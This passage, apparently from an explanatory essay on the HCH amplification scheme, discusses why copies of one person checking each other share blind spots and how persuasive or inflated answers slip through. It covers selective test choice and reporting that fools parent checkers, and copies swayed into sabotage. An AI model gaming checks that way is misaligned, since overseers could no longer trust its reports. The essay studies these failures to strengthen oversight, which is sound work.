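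Asking more copies to check the same answer doesn't solve the problem. Let b be the share of inflated answers that no Hugh notices, and let c be the chance that a copy catches any of the others. If m copies check independently and the parent rejects an answer when any of them objects, the share that gets through is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)ᵐ.

Extra checkers shrink the second term but never the first.

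In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses groups made up of copies of himself. He thinks a large group could cope if one copy happened to feel a one-day-in-a-million urge to watch the world burn, because the others would be behaving normally. But if a clever argument for sabotaging the group persuades one copy, showing it to ten copies produces ten saboteurs.

Using different people as checkers should help, though not as much as one might expect. Software engineers have faced a similar question when running two different programs so that one can cover for the other. *Reasoning about the Reliability* reports that experiments and theoretical models show engineers can't assume the two programs fail independently. The paper also argues against dismissing the method, because experience with it in industry has been good. If even different programs tend to fail together,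 copies of one person are likely to do so much more.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a simulation in which four automatic checkers with independent blind spots checked every answer, and any one of them could reject it. This cut the blind-spot rate from 76% to 40%. The paper presents the simulation as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as evidence of how large the effect is in real language models. Four copies of Hugh would have the same blind spots, so they would not get this benefit.

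Christiano hopes to get around shared blind spots by making the questions simpler. If the group breaks a question into small enough pieces, perhaps no copy will read enough of an argument to be persuaded by it. The flood copy's parent could ask one fresh copy to list the river records that the answer mentions, and another to list the records that exist. Comparing the lists would reveal the missing gauge without either copy having to judge whether the answer was convincing.

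To make "simple" more precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that someone making up questions at random, by various methods, would come up with Q. The simplest questions are therefore the ones that would come up most often. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million such questions contained none that could turn a careful person against the group, but not with 10³⁰. He isn't sure where in between the danger begins.

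This method has a drawback. In Christiano's example, a French sentence is translated worse because no translator may see the whole of it. Likewise, the two lists show that a gauge is missing, but someone may need to read a good deal about the river to decide whether the tributary justified leaving it out.

Christiano also anticipated part of Wentworth's argument. He notes that ideas and behaviours spreading through a group of well-meaning copies are under selection pressure, and could come to pursue goals of their own. He thinks his methods can probably deal with this if researchers apply them to whole groups as well as to individuals. But he finds the problem complicated and confusing, and says the tools for analysing it are missing.

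### Testing answers against the world

Joe Collman suggested to Wentworth that HCH is especially vulnerable to this kind of selection because its copies rarely test their answers against the world. He asked whether Wentworth would be less worried about people in a science lab, who could run suitable experiments on a large proportion of the subquestions. In the flood case, a surveyor could measure the marks that past floods left on the old bridge. Their heights don't depend on how persuasively the flood copy writes, so comparing them with its answer could reveal a mistake that no Hugh would have noticed by reading.

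*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a more formal reason to want such tests. It analyses committees of AI model calls that build a solution step by step, with some calls proposing steps and others criticising or comparing them. To make progress, the committee needs at least one good proposal and some signal to distinguish it from bad ones. Repeated comparisons can strengthen a weak signal, but drawing more samples can't create one. Software tests can provide a signal at each step, though passing them doesn't prove that the final answer is right.

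By the same reasoning, adding copies of Hugh could make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose a copy comparing two answers prefers the sound one 60% of the time. If eleven copies judge independently, the majority will prefer it about 75% of the time. But if the unsound answer is written more confidently, and this lowers each copy's chance of choosing correctly to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time.

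Tests would have to be frequent, as Collman proposed. In the model, only a test can stop an inflated answer that no Hugh notices. When parents at every level run tests, the tests need to catch more than 90% of such answers. When only every third level can run them, the share of such answers can grow a thousandfold between tests, so each round has to catch more than 99.9%.

It also matters who chooses the tests and reports the results. A copy can order an easy test, as the flood copy did when it sent the surveyor to measure the riverbed. Test results can also be selected. Suppose a wrong estimate has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If a copy runs ten independent tests, the estimate will pass at least one about 40% of the time, and a parent that hears only about the successes will be reassured. To prevent this, the parent could choose the tests itself or ask for a list of every test run.

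Some questions have no good test. Marks on a bridge can show how high past floods rose, but the city can't wait a century to find out how often the river will flood. The city could instead give the tree the records up to 1950 and ask it to predict the floods since then, provided Hugh didn't already know about them.

Wentworth told Collman that he would be much more optimistic about HCH if the copies could run experiments. Without experiments, he would expect copies of himself to be fairly pessimistic about their chances and to spend a huge part of their effort on staying in touch with reality. He didn't think this would be fatal, because what people already know about the world contains far more evidence than any experiment has ever produced, and people outside the tree could still experiment on the copies.

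Collman also pointed out that a team could replace Hugh, such as Wentworth, Christiano, Dai and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that different levels of the tree could use different people. An answer that got past Hugh would then go to someone with different blind spots at the next level. But if Hugh and a second person took alternate levels, with ten children per parent, the second person would have to catch more than 99% of what Hugh couldn't see. Mixing people would also bring back some of the conflicting interests that a tree of identical copies was supposed to avoid.

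### How bad it might be

Rohin Shah agrees that this kind of selection is relevant and could be a major problem for schemes like HCH. But he doesn't think there is much real-world evidence that it is enough, by itself, to make teams of agents not worth having.

Ordinary organisations give his view some support. In the version of the model where nobody checks, almost every report is inflated after three levels, yet companies with more than three levels of management still build bridges. People evidently catch many bad reports or get by in spite of them. We can't infer from this whether Hugh's parents would catch more than 90% of bad reports, since a company's managers differ from one another and customers eventually find out whether its products work. Wentworth thinks that selection among ideas does significantly cripple present-day civilisation, but this is his overall impression, and he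 gives no measurement.

Wentworth is less worried about a tree of people chosen for the purpose. He doesn't think selection among messages would cripple copies of himself, because they would be looking out for that sort of thing. He isn't confident of this, and he is much more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. Watchfulness should help a copy distrust suspiciously tidy estimates and urgent messages addressed to the top of the tree, but it helps less with errors he wouldn't recognise even when looking for them.

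He also distrusts his own optimism, since he thinks most people overrate a bureaucracy made up of copies of themselves. In HCH, such overconfidence would lower d, because if Hugh overrates a tree of Hughs, every parent in the tree does too and will check its children's answers less carefully than it should.
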